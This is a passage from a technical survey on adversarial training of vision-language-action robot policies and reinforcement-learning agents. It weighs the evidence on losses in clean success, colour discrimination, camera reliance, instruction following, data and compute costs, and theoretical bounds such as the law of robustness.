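On a physical robot, *StableVLA* succeeded in 24 of 40 clean trials and the ordinary adapter in 23 of 40. The robustness tests used sensor noise, blur, oil on the lens and similar disturbances, but no optimized attack. An attacker could search for a perturbation that varies together with the useful channels, and nothing obvious would make the gate suppress it.

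### Does a theorem require a clean loss?

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, states that adversarial fine-tuning typically costs VLA models 5% to 15% of their clean accuracy, but cites no measurement for that range. None of the average drops in this section is that large. Tai also proves an upper bound on the sum of capability and robustness:

$$I(A^*;A)+\big[I(A;\tilde A)-I(A;\delta)\big]\;\le\;H(A^*)+I(X;\tilde X).$$

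Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is entropy. $A^*$ is the demonstrator's action, $A$ and $\tilde A$ are the policy's actions without and with an attack, $X$ and $\tilde X$ are the clean and attacked observations, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Capability is how much the policy's action reveals about the demonstrator's. Robustness is how much it reveals about the action under attack, minus what it reveals about the perturbation.

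The bound is correct but too loose to force a trade-off. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, Tai estimates $H(A^*)$ at 26 nats (a unit of information) and $I(X;\tilde X)$ at about 5,000 nats for a pixel budget of 4/255. A policy that always reproduced the demonstrator's action, even under attack, would have a capability of 26 nats and a robustness of at most 26, for a total of at most 52. A tighter version of the bound, specific to OpenVLA's encoder, limits the total to 86 to 142 nats at 8/255. This is still above 52, so the theorem does not imply that a robust VLA model must lose clean success.

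### Clean changes and robustness gains compared

Encoder tuning against optimized patches remains the closest comparison in which a worst-case search supplies all the training disturbances. In the tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, it lowered clean success in all six combinations of model and suite. If rises and falls were equally likely and the combinations independent, six falls would have a 1 in 64 chance of occurring. Together, the six results are better evidence of a small loss than any single comparison in the table, although the two π0 tests are not fully independent because they share an encoder.

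The ± figures below cover only sampling error. The robustness gains come from each study's own tests, so a larger gain does not mean a better defence.

| Method and model | Clean change in points | Robustness gain in points | Perturbations in training | Clean episodes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA, π0 (Guo and colleagues) | −0.5 ± 1.2 | +14.0, mean of 17 types | Worst-case action and pixel noise, plus input changes chosen by a bandit | Not stated; 2,000 assumed |
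| Random augmentation, π0 (Guo and colleagues) | −1.2 ± 1.3 | −0.8, same 17 types | Randomly chosen input changes | Not stated; 2,000 assumed |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA (Xie and colleagues) | −1.00 ± 6.4 | +12.6, types seen in training | Random text and image changes of rising severity, then clean data | Not stated; about 400 inferred |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT (Xie and colleagues) | −0.75 ± 2.7 | +14.5, types seen in training | Same | Same |
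| STRONG-VLA, π0 (Xie and colleagues) | +2.75 ± 3.9 | +16.5, types seen in training | Same | Same |
| *StableVLA* adapter | +0.5 ± 1.2 | +20.6, severe image corruptions | None beyond mild cropping and colour changes | 2,000 |
| Encoder tuning, mean of three models on two suites (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | −1.7 ± 1.8 | +52.8, patches optimized against the original policies | Optimized patches | 500 per suite |

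## Generalization to new objects, colours and instructions

The small changes in clean success after robust training of manipulation policies were measured mostly on tasks that also appeared in training. A policy can keep its score on those tasks and still lose an ability that other tasks need. Robust training pairs one action with many altered versions of an observation, so the policy learns to ignore whatever the alterations change.

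Training a policy to ignore changes in a property is useful when that property never matters. *InfiNoVA* (2026), for example, pairs each recorded action with images from new camera angles, which encourages the policy to act the same way wherever the camera is. But an object's colour is essential to some tasks, even though it is irrelevant to others.

### When a policy stops using a cue

Suppose a robot must move left or right depending on an object's colour. The colour signal $x$ is $+m$ or $-m$, the correct action is $+1$ or $-1$ respectively, and the policy outputs $wx$. Let $s=wm$ be the share of the correct movement that the policy makes on a clean image. During training, a disturbance shifts $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$.

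If the shift is random and uniform, the expected squared error is $(1-s)^2+s^2\varepsilon^2/(3m^2)$, which is smallest at

$$s=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2/(3m^2)} .$$

A worst-case adversary always shifts the signal towards the other colour, so the error is $1-s(1-\varepsilon/m)$ for any $s$ between 0 and 1. When $\varepsilon$ is below $m$, this error falls as $s$ rises, so the best policy still uses colour fully ($s=1$). When $\varepsilon$ is above $m$, the adversary can make each colour look like the other, so the best policy ignores colour ($s=0$).

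| Budget ε, as a multiple of m | Share of the movement after random augmentation | Share after worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 71% | 0% |
| 2 | 43% | 0% |
| 4 | 16% | 0% |

By this calculation, the usual pixel budget of 8/255 could erase the difference between two similar shades, but not between bright red and bright blue, which are far more than 16 steps apart.

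The threshold disappears if a second cue, such as the object's shape or usual position, gives the same information as colour. The policy can then fit the training data perfectly using only the undisturbed cue, so training favours ignoring colour even when the disturbance is small. Clean success does not change on the training tasks, because the second cue is still present, and drops only on tasks where colour is the only cue.

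### A robot that could no longer tell red from blue

Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with broad random colour changes. Their "naive" augmentation shifts the hue anywhere on the colour wheel, multiplies saturation by up to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and makes smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. They tested the policy on normal images, on greyscale images and under a spotlight they had optimized to make the robot fail.

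| LIBERO suite | Clean success, standard → augmented | Greyscale images, standard → augmented | Optimized spotlight, standard → augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% → 79.4% | 0.0% → 80.1% | 0.0% → 78.8% |
| Object | 89.4% → 89.8% | 10.0% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 93.2% |
| Long | 58.4% → 50.2% | 0.0% → 47.8% | 0.0% → 47.2% |

On Spatial and Object, the augmentation seems to provide a defence with almost no loss of clean success. Only the drop on Long is larger than sampling error, and it is unclear from the suite averages whether that drop came from tasks that need colour. The clean tests may also slightly understate the loss, because they included shadows and reflections that were absent from training, which probably hurt the standard model more than the augmented one.

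The greyscale results show that the augmented model did not need colour for these tasks, but not whether it could still use colour when necessary. Watanabe and colleagues tested this on a physical SO-101 arm, which was instructed to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The 240 demonstrations covered every combination of the balls' four starting positions, so the model could not identify the correct ball from its shape or position.

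The published percentages imply the following counts in 80 clean trials per model.

| Model and training | Correct ball | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, standard | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA, naive augmentation | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| π0.5, standard | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| π0.5, naive augmentation | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5, hue fixed | 41 | 39 | 0 |

With naive augmentation, SmolVLA lost the ability to choose between the balls, doing no better than chance. Its other failures fell from 15 to 4, so it had become better at handling the balls. The 30-point fall in clean success is the net result of these two changes. On another task, with only a red ball to pick up, clean successes rose from 27 to 31 out of 40 trials. With only that test, the augmentation would have seemed harmless.

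The full range of hue shifts explains why the policy picks the correct ball only at chance. On the standard colour wheel, red is at 0° and blue at 240°. A shift of 120° turns the blue ball red and the red ball green, while the instruction and the demonstrated action stay the same. The policy therefore sees examples in which "blue" means the ball that looks red. Over all possible shifts, a ball's apparent hue gives no information about which ball the instruction means.

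The images still contained enough information to solve the task, because colour augmentation usually applies one shift to the whole image, which preserves the angle between the two hues. A policy could in principle learn which ball is 120° ahead of the other, but none learned this in 100,000 training steps.

Watanabe and colleagues froze SmolVLA's vision encoder during training, so its features should still contain colour information, although they describe the encoder as having turned into a greyscale processor. The layers that produce the actions must have learned to ignore that information. Retraining only those layers on images with correct hues might restore the lost ability, but they did not test this.

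### Keeping the hue fixed

Watanabe and colleagues' defence, ChromaGuard, makes the same changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but leaves hue unchanged. On the red and blue balls, it raised SmolVLA's clean success from 78.8% to 95.0%, a gain with a sampling margin of about ±10 points. Both models trained for the same number of steps on the same demonstrations. Under the spotlight, success was 88.8% with ChromaGuard, 37.5% with naive augmentation and 21.3% with standard training.

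The π0.5 results provide little evidence about whether either defence preserves colour discrimination. Even after standard training, π0.5 picked the correct ball about as often as the wrong one, so it had no colour discrimination to lose. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause.

A harder test used red and pink balls, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard varies. ChromaGuard picked the correct ball in 33 of 40 clean trials and the wrong one in 3, compared with 26 and 13 after standard training. Varying a property therefore does not always teach the policy to ignore it, probably because multiplying the saturation of the whole image usually leaves the red ball more saturated than the pink one. The policy can then still compare the balls, even though their absolute saturation is unreliable. Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard chose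 the wrong ball in 11 of 40 trials, so a coloured light can still hide the difference.

Milder augmentation was a poor substitute for choosing the right property. With hue fixed and saturation and brightness varied over much narrower ranges, SmolVLA never grasped the wrong ball in 40 clean trials, but it succeeded only 45.0% of the time under the spotlight.

Naive augmentation and ChromaGuard both draw their changes at random, so the study does not measure how adversarial training affects colour vision. An adversary with the full range of hues would search for the shift that makes the wrong ball resemble the requested one, and would probably discourage the use of colour at least as strongly. An adversary limited to 8/255 per pixel could not make that shift.

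### Policies with more than one camera

Many robot arms have one camera beside the workspace and another on the wrist. When both show where an object is, their views are redundant, and robust training can make the policy rely less on one and more on the other.

Suppose the main camera gives a signal of strength 1.2 and the wrist camera gives one of strength 1.0, and each is disturbed by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. A worst-case adversary pushes both signals in the harmful direction, so the error is $\varepsilon(w_1+w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the policy's weights on the two cameras. Among policies that produce the correct action on clean inputs, the one with the smallest worst-case error uses only the main camera. Independent random disturbances partly cancel, so their expected squared error is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$. With random disturbances, the best of these policies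 takes about 59% of its action from the main camera and 41% from the wrist camera.

Searching for worst-case perturbations during training can push a policy to rely on one of its two cameras, even where random augmentation would keep both in use. The policy would then work on clean images only until the arm blocked that camera's view.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite *Does Adversarial Training Improve Generalization in Multi-View VLAs?* (Waseda, Kurita and Echizen, 2026) for "view collapse" under adversarial training, which presumably means relying too much on one camera, but they give no clean success rates from it. Their own tests of OpenVLA-OFT give a hint that the policy's reliance shifted between cameras. On the Long suite, the original policy succeeded 48.2% of the time with a patch in the wrist camera and 68.4% with one in the main camera. After adversarial tuning of the encoder, the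 main-camera patch did more damage, with a success rate of 86.8% against 90.8% for the wrist-camera patch.

That reversal is weak evidence because the 4-point gap after tuning is barely larger than sampling error and the patches were optimized against the original policy. A direct test would blank out each camera in turn, before and after adversarial training, and measure clean success.

Such a test also needs a control with standard training. *MaskVLA* (2026) reports that multi-camera policies often develop a strong bias towards the main camera even without adversarial training, and randomly masks that camera during training to counteract the bias.

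### Instructions that a policy can ignore

A policy can easily learn to ignore language. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a demonstration may contain hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction. If each scene in the training data goes with a single task, the policy can recognize the task from the images and doesn't need the instruction.

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller model that they trained from scratch, on 28 simulated tasks with one or two robot arms. They gave each policy the original instruction, a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random words or no instruction.

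Paraphrasing the instructions lowered ACT's average success by 0.28% with one arm and 0.57% with two, and π0.5's by 19.16% and 24.0%. These figures are probably percentage points, because the paper also gives a relative fall of 63.6% for π0.5 with two arms.

ACT's success hardly changed when instructions were reworded, but it hardly changed under the other three conditions either. A policy that follows instructions should stop doing the original task when it is instructed to do another. Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT ignores language, which would explain why it seems far more robust to wording. ACT also had higher clean success than π0.5, so the clean score did not reveal this problem.

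Robust training on altered instructions could produce the same false success. The gains on disturbed instructions reported for RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA would be misleading if either policy had learned to infer the task from the scene. LIBERO's Goal suite offers a partial check because its ten tasks share the same objects and layout, so a policy that ignored the instruction could complete only about one in ten. Success well above that rate would show that the policy still uses the instruction, but not that it can follow an unfamiliar one.

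Policies trained on varied wording can still be sensitive to how an instruction is phrased. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) found that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove in every attempt when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of attempts when told to "switch on the hot plate". The success rate of a π0 policy fine-tuned on rephrased instructions still changed by up to 61 points after small edits to the wording.

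Cui left the policy unchanged and used a language model to rewrite each instruction into wording that the policy handles well. On LIBERO, this raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8%. Such a rewriter can still produce bad wording, but it cannot reduce the policy's ability to follow language.

### New layouts and new tasks

LIBERO-PRO tests whether a policy has learned a task or memorized a movement. It changes one thing at a time in LIBERO's scenes: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. The table gives mean success over the four suites, calculated from the results Singh and Kanjilal (2026) collected in *RageVLA*.

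| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA, smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Objects swap positions | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| New task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |

RageVLA is an example of random augmentation that appears to help. Singh and Kanjilal expanded LIBERO's human demonstrations, 50 for each of 130 tasks, into 132,610 training trajectories with new layouts, surroundings and wording. When they moved an object, they also moved the demonstrated path of the gripper:

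$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}}=\tilde T_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{gripper}} ,$$

where each $T$ is a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new scene. This keeps the gripper's motion relative to the object unchanged. A simulator replayed every new trajectory, and only the successful ones entered the data.

Standard adversarial training alters the image but keeps the action the same, which trains the policy to respond less to the altered property. RageVLA's data instead train the policy to respond correctly to an object's position. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the object positions given to the policy but left the camera images unchanged, success on the original Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was using the positions rather than replaying a memorized path.

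RageVLA succeeded in 96% of standard LIBERO episodes, slightly below the best policies. When object appearance changed, its weakest result was 45%, on the Long suite, where π0.5 reached 92%. This may be because Singh and Kanjilal did not vary colours or textures in training. π0.5's far greater visual pretraining and the difference in architecture may also contribute to the gap. The effect of the augmentation on clean success and generalization remains uncertain without a RageVLA model trained on the original demonstrations for comparison.

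In a more controlled comparison, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) trains π0.5 with a frozen language model, three random seeds per method and equal numbers of steps. On the Spatial suite, its ECT training data raised success with swapped positions from 52.7% to 72.1%, and clean success was 96.5%, compared with 95.9% for standard data. Success on changed tasks did not improve (22.3% with standard data, 18.5% with ECT). Generalization to new layouts can therefore improve without lowering clean success, though the improvement may not extend to new tasks.

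The result was less favourable when training updated the whole model. Clean success was 95.8% with the full ECT method and 98.4% with the official π0.5 model. This 2.6-point drop is slightly larger than the sampling margin of about ±2.1 points. With swapped positions, success was 26.2 points higher with full ECT. The two models may differ in more than the method, so the method may not explain the whole drop in clean success.

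LIBERO-PRO's new-task scores also depend on which instruction the policy receives. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual test program takes the instruction from the file name, which does not change with the task. The policy therefore receives the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal. In an independent test that supplied the new instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 26% of episodes instead of 1%. The same flaw makes the test with reworded instructions identical to the standard test.

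This affects a trade-off that Xu, Zhu and colleagues infer from LIBERO-PRO. They compare π0.5 with LangForce, a method that strengthens the link between instructions and actions. LangForce averaged about 21% success on new tasks and 7% with swapped positions, while π0.5 averaged 1% on new tasks and 21% with swapped positions. They suggest that relying heavily on language suppressed the visual cues needed for new layouts. If π0.5's true score on new tasks is nearer 26%, LangForce gained nothing there. Xu, Zhu and colleagues' own method, which trains the action layers on images before introducing language, averaged about 28% on new tasks and 27% with swapped positions, so the two abilities do not have to compete.

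### Tests that worst-case training still lacks

None of these results on layouts, tasks or instructions comes from an adversarially trained policy. Guo and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (in their work on encoder tuning) and Zhang, Yang and colleagues did train against worst-case disturbances, but they reported clean scores only for tasks the policies had trained on. It is therefore unknown how much adversarial training lowers clean success on unseen objects, LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus.

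The closest evidence for robot policies comes from reusing the Spatial suite's encoder update on other suites, which lowered clean success there about four times as much as direct tuning did. This did not test unseen tasks, because the rest of each policy had already learned the tasks in those suites.

For image classifiers, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that earlier training on adversarial viewpoints made networks more robust mainly for known objects. Its own method reportedly also helps with unseen objects. Both findings concern robustness to new viewpoints and don't show how clean accuracy changes.

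Most adversarial training of VLA models has used OpenVLA or π0. Both score zero on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, so those tests cannot detect harm from adversarial training in these models. The appearance test is more useful because both models start above 90%. LIBERO-Plus should also be more sensitive than standard LIBERO, because released models with nearly equal clean scores differ widely on it.

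A study would also need several training runs. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, success with swapped positions had a standard deviation of up to 7.3 points between random seeds. With that much variation and three seeds per method, the 95% margin on the difference between two methods is about ±17 points, so the study could miss a substantial loss.

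## Demonstrations, interaction and computation needed

Adversarial training can require labelled demonstrations, which take an operator's time, environment steps, which take simulator time or wear out a physical robot, and gradient computations, which take processor time. A method may need less of one and more of another. RobustVLA uses the same demonstrations as standard π0 but computes several times as many gradients.

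### Examples needed for accuracy and for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that a robust classifier can need many more labelled examples than an accurate one. In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the $d$ input features follow

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,$$

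where $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to estimate $\theta^*$ from examples.

A single example $(x_1,y_1)$ is enough for standard accuracy. The classifier uses the weights $w=y_1x_1$, predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, and errs at most 1% of the time. Each weight is a very noisy estimate, but the noise mostly cancels in a sum over many features.

Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels. An adversary who shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, noise included. If the learner averages $n$ examples, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. When that noise dominates, the attack removes about $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ from a score that averages $d$, so the classifier withstands it only if $n$ exceeds roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$.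 At the largest allowed noise, $\sigma^2$ grows as $\sqrt d$, so the number of examples needed grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

Suppose $d=150{,}528$, as for a 224-by-224 colour image, each entry of $\theta^*$ is $\pm1$, and $\sigma=11.8$. A classifier trained on one example then has a clean error of about 0.3%. An adversarial perturbation with budget $\varepsilon=0.25$, a small fraction of $\sigma$, makes the same classifier fail on more than 99.9% of inputs. Reducing the robust error to 1% takes about a dozen examples.

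No other learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues show that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any classifier is close to 50%. The adversary can subtract the best available estimate of the class mean from each input, which makes the two classes look alike.

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the type of input. In a second model, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both clean and robust accuracy. In experiments, a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, where each pixel is close to black or white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose images are more like camera images of a robot's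 workspace.

### What carries over to imitation learning

The theorem compares the data needed for robust accuracy with the data needed for clean accuracy, not the clean accuracy of robust and standard classifiers. In the Gaussian model, the averaged weights that resist attack are also accurate on clean inputs, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. The staircase example of Raghunathan and colleagues is closer to the question of whether adversarial training lowers a robot's clean task success, because robust fitting in that example needs more data to predict well on clean inputs.

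The image experiments have the same limitation. Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off with much less training data than robust accuracy did. But for each subset and attack strength, they plotted the best result from any of their networks. The best clean accuracy usually came from standard training, so the clean curve mostly describes networks trained that way.

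The $\sqrt d$ factor should not be applied to robot demonstrations either. Neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical, so 25 demonstrations contain far fewer independent examples than frames. A VLA model also starts with pretrained visual features, so it does not have to learn everything from the demonstrations. A robot policy can probably still have enough data to succeed on clean inputs but too little to succeed under attack.

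### Fewer demonstrations for robust success on a real arm

Guo and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for one task, picking up a blue bowl on a blue plate with a Fairino FR5 arm. They disturbed the robot's actions, camera images, surroundings and instructions. The published percentages are consistent with ten trials for each kind of disturbance, or 40 per policy.

| Demonstrations | RobustVLA, perturbed | π0, perturbed | Both, unperturbed |
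|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 50 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 65.0% | 100% |

With 25 demonstrations, RobustVLA's success rate under perturbation was 27.5 points higher than π0's with 100, with a sampling margin of about ±17 points. On this task, RobustVLA needed at most a quarter as many demonstrations to match π0's best robust success rate. Guo and colleagues say that π0 levels off at 65%, but its 5-point rise from 50 to 100 demonstrations has a margin of about ±21 points, so π0 could still be improving quickly.

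The saving is plausible because each perturbed copy of a recording is an additional labelled example, while π0 has only the original demonstrations. The test also used the same types of camera disturbance as the simulated tests, and several of these resemble the disturbances used in training. The saving may be smaller for disturbances the designers did not anticipate.

Every unperturbed score was 100%, so the number of demonstrations each model needs for clean success is unknown. π0 might need 5 and RobustVLA 20, for example. Measuring this would have required smaller training sets, or a harder task on which 25 demonstrations were not enough.

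### Environment steps, including the adversary's

In reinforcement learning, how much more interaction adversarial training needs depends on whether the count includes the steps used to train the adversary. ATLA's policy and adversary each collect the same amount of experience. Liang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for standard PPO. If the 5 million steps cover both networks, the policy trained on 2.5 million, only 0.5 million more than standard PPO.

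They also retrained the robust agents with 2 million steps in total. The table gives clean returns at 2 million steps, then the return with the full budget where that was larger.

| Agent | Full budget | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 2 million | 7,117 | 4,472 | 3,167 |
| ATLA with smoothness penalty | 5 million | 4,817 → 6,157 | 2,664 → 3,842 | 3,265 → 3,291 |
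| PA-ATLA | 5 million | 5,023 → 6,289 | 3,047 → 4,178 | 3,429 → 3,449 |
| RADIAL | 4 million | 4,683 → 4,724 | 2,143 → 5,251 | 3,687 → 3,740 |
| WocaR | 2 million | 6,032 | 4,156 | 3,616 |

On Hopper, every robust agent matched the standard agent's return within 2 million steps. On Walker2d, only RADIAL matched it, between 2 and 4 million steps. On HalfCheetah, no robust agent matched it, even with 2.5 times the standard budget.

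Part of the apparent loss of clean return comes from ending training too early. ATLA's shortfall on Walker2d was 40% at 2 million steps and 14% at 5 million. On Ant, ending training at 7.5 million steps instead of 10 million lowered the clean returns of ATLA, PA-ATLA and RADIAL by 14% to 21%, so these agents were probably still improving late in training.

The standard LSTM agent that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained is a fairer baseline for ATLA because the architectures match. On both HalfCheetah and Walker2d, ATLA's clean return was below that agent's at 2 million steps and above it at 5 million. Adversarial training therefore seems to delay clean performance rather than permanently reduce it, although this comparison uses single agents from two sets of experiments.

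*Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) plots the return of simulated driving agents during training. One method trained the driver without attacks for a million steps, then trained only the adversary for another million, during which the driver's return stayed flat. Alternating between the two every 10,000 steps removed this delay, but the driver ended up weaker because it had trained against weaker attacks.

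PA-ATLA also makes the adversary easier to train. ATLA's adversary has to choose a change to every sensor reading, which on Ant means 111 numbers per step. In PA-ATLA, it chooses only a harmful action, and a gradient step then finds false readings that lead the policy to take that action. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) recommends PA-ATLA when computing resources are limited.

In some experiments, adversarial training needed no extra interaction. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave standard and adversarially trained agents the same number of steps and reported higher returns after adversarial training, even with Mountain Car's default physics. But when Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried the same kind of training with PPO, a stronger baseline, clean return fell by 26% on HalfCheetah and 39% on Ant.

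Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six robust methods for 2 million steps each, using the same small feedforward network. Their ATLA agent had a clean Walker2d return of 6,132, more than twice the 2,664 that Liang and colleagues measured after the same number of steps. Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator, increased the attack strength gradually and discarded settings with poor clean returns. They list no clean return for standard PPO, so their results don't show how much clean return each method lost.

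Their own method, Advis, needs no interaction steps for an adversary. It reuses the runs collected for ordinary training and reweights each one by how much more or less likely the recorded actions would have been under attack. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three tasks. Its clean return on Hopper was the lowest, at 2,600 compared with 3,106 to 3,555 for the other methods, so saving interaction did not by itself preserve clean performance there.

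### Gradient computations per update

A standard update runs the network forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradients. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so an update with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation.

The exact ratio depends on which weights are being trained. A full backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, one for the gradients of the internal features and one for those of the weights. The attack doesn't need the weight gradients. If the software skips them, an attack step takes about as much compute as two forward passes and a standard update as much as three, so adding ten attack steps to each update multiplies the compute by $23/3\approx7.7$. With LoRA, most weights are frozen and standard training also skips most of the weight gradients, which brings the ratio back towards eleven.

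Each RobustVLA update takes nine forward and backward passes: six for the attack steps, one for the clean loss and two for the robust losses. This falls to seven if the program reuses the loss from the last attack step. Its 30,000 updates therefore take about as much computation as 210,000 to 270,000 standard ones, so the comparison with π0 used equal training steps but not equal computation.

For small policies trained in a simulator, training time usually increases less, because running the simulator also takes time. Andam and colleagues found that on HalfCheetah, four robust methods took 1.9 to 2.1 times as long to train as standard PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. With a similar batch size, Advis took 1.4 times as long. WocaR runs 50 gradient steps to find the worst action, but Liang and colleagues report that these take only 18% of its training time.

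### Ways to reduce the computation

Single-step attacks reduce the computation to about twice that of standard training, but the network may learn to resist only those attacks, as happened on CIFAR-10. But more steps are not always better. Like the search in TRADES, the search for the smoothness penalty needs random noise to move away from the clean input. Andam and colleagues found that the original code added too little noise early in training, and that later projects copied the error. In their tests, a one-step method that measured the gradient at a point slightly away from the clean observation found larger changes in the policy's output than a ten-step search did.

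Other methods replace the search with a calculation, as RADIAL does with its output bounds. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) reports that using bounds that are quick to compute cut RADIAL's computing time to about two thirds of SA-PPO's. RADIAL also spends the first quarter of training on standard updates, which need no bounds. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) needs no attacks because it trains a new policy to imitate an existing one, using a loss designed to make the new policy robust. Across five games, this took 27% as long as adversarial training with 20 attack steps, excluding the time to train the existing policy.

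Tuning only the visual encoder avoids running the rest of the policy if the loss depends only on the encoder's features. If the encoder accounts for a tenth of the policy's computation, an encoder update with ten attack steps takes about $11\times0.1=1.1$ times as much computation as a standard update of the whole policy.

Reusing perturbations spreads the computation for the search over many updates. Xu and colleagues' patch improves by one step per update, so it becomes stronger without a long search. For perturbations specific to one image, the program can train on the same batch several times in a row, using each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the next change to the pixels. The perturbation is then always based on slightly outdated weights, and repeating batches leaves fewer updates for new data.

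### Measuring clean sample efficiency directly

Training standard and adversarial policies on 5, 10, 20 and 50 demonstrations per task, with each smaller set contained in the next, would directly test how many more demonstrations adversarial training needs. Both policies should have the same number of updates, several training seeds and the same starting states in the clean tests. If the standard policy reaches 80% clean success with $N_s$ demonstrations and the adversarial one with $N_r$, adversarial training needs $N_r/N_s$ times as many demonstrations to reach that level. A control trained with random augmentation would show how much of the difference comes from the worst-case search.

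A drop in success measured with only one amount of data can't show the ratio by which demonstrations must increase to make up for it. If success rises by 10 points each time the data double, a 2-point drop corresponds to $2^{0.2}\approx1.15$ times as many demonstrations. If it rises by only 1 point per doubling, the same drop corresponds to four times as many. The target success rate should therefore lie where success rises steeply with more data, because sampling error also affects the ratio less there. With 500 episodes per policy and a rise of 10 points per doubling, a ±5-point margin on the difference in success leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

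For reinforcement learning, researchers could plot clean return against all simulator steps, including the adversary's, and record when each agent's return rises above a fixed level and stays there. They could also train a second standard agent for as much computing time as the adversarially trained one, to see what the same computation achieves without an adversary.

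## Whether larger models lose less

A larger network can represent more complicated functions, so it might resist perturbations without becoming less accurate on clean inputs. But the drop in clean success shrinks with size only if extra parameters raise clean success more under adversarial training than under standard training. Few studies train both an adversarial and a standard model at every size, so most of the evidence shows how size affects only one of the two.

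### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions, $p$ the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels. If the mean squared training error is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $h$, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

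$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{h}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit $n$ examples, but its Lipschitz constant must then be of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values per example. Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so $nd$ is about 150 million. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

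The proof is a counting argument that assumes each label is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ bounded weights can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. At least one of these is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

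The theorem needs several conditions:

- The weights have a bounded size, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function stays close to its average on almost all of them. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere do, and the theorem also covers mixtures.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits some of that noise.

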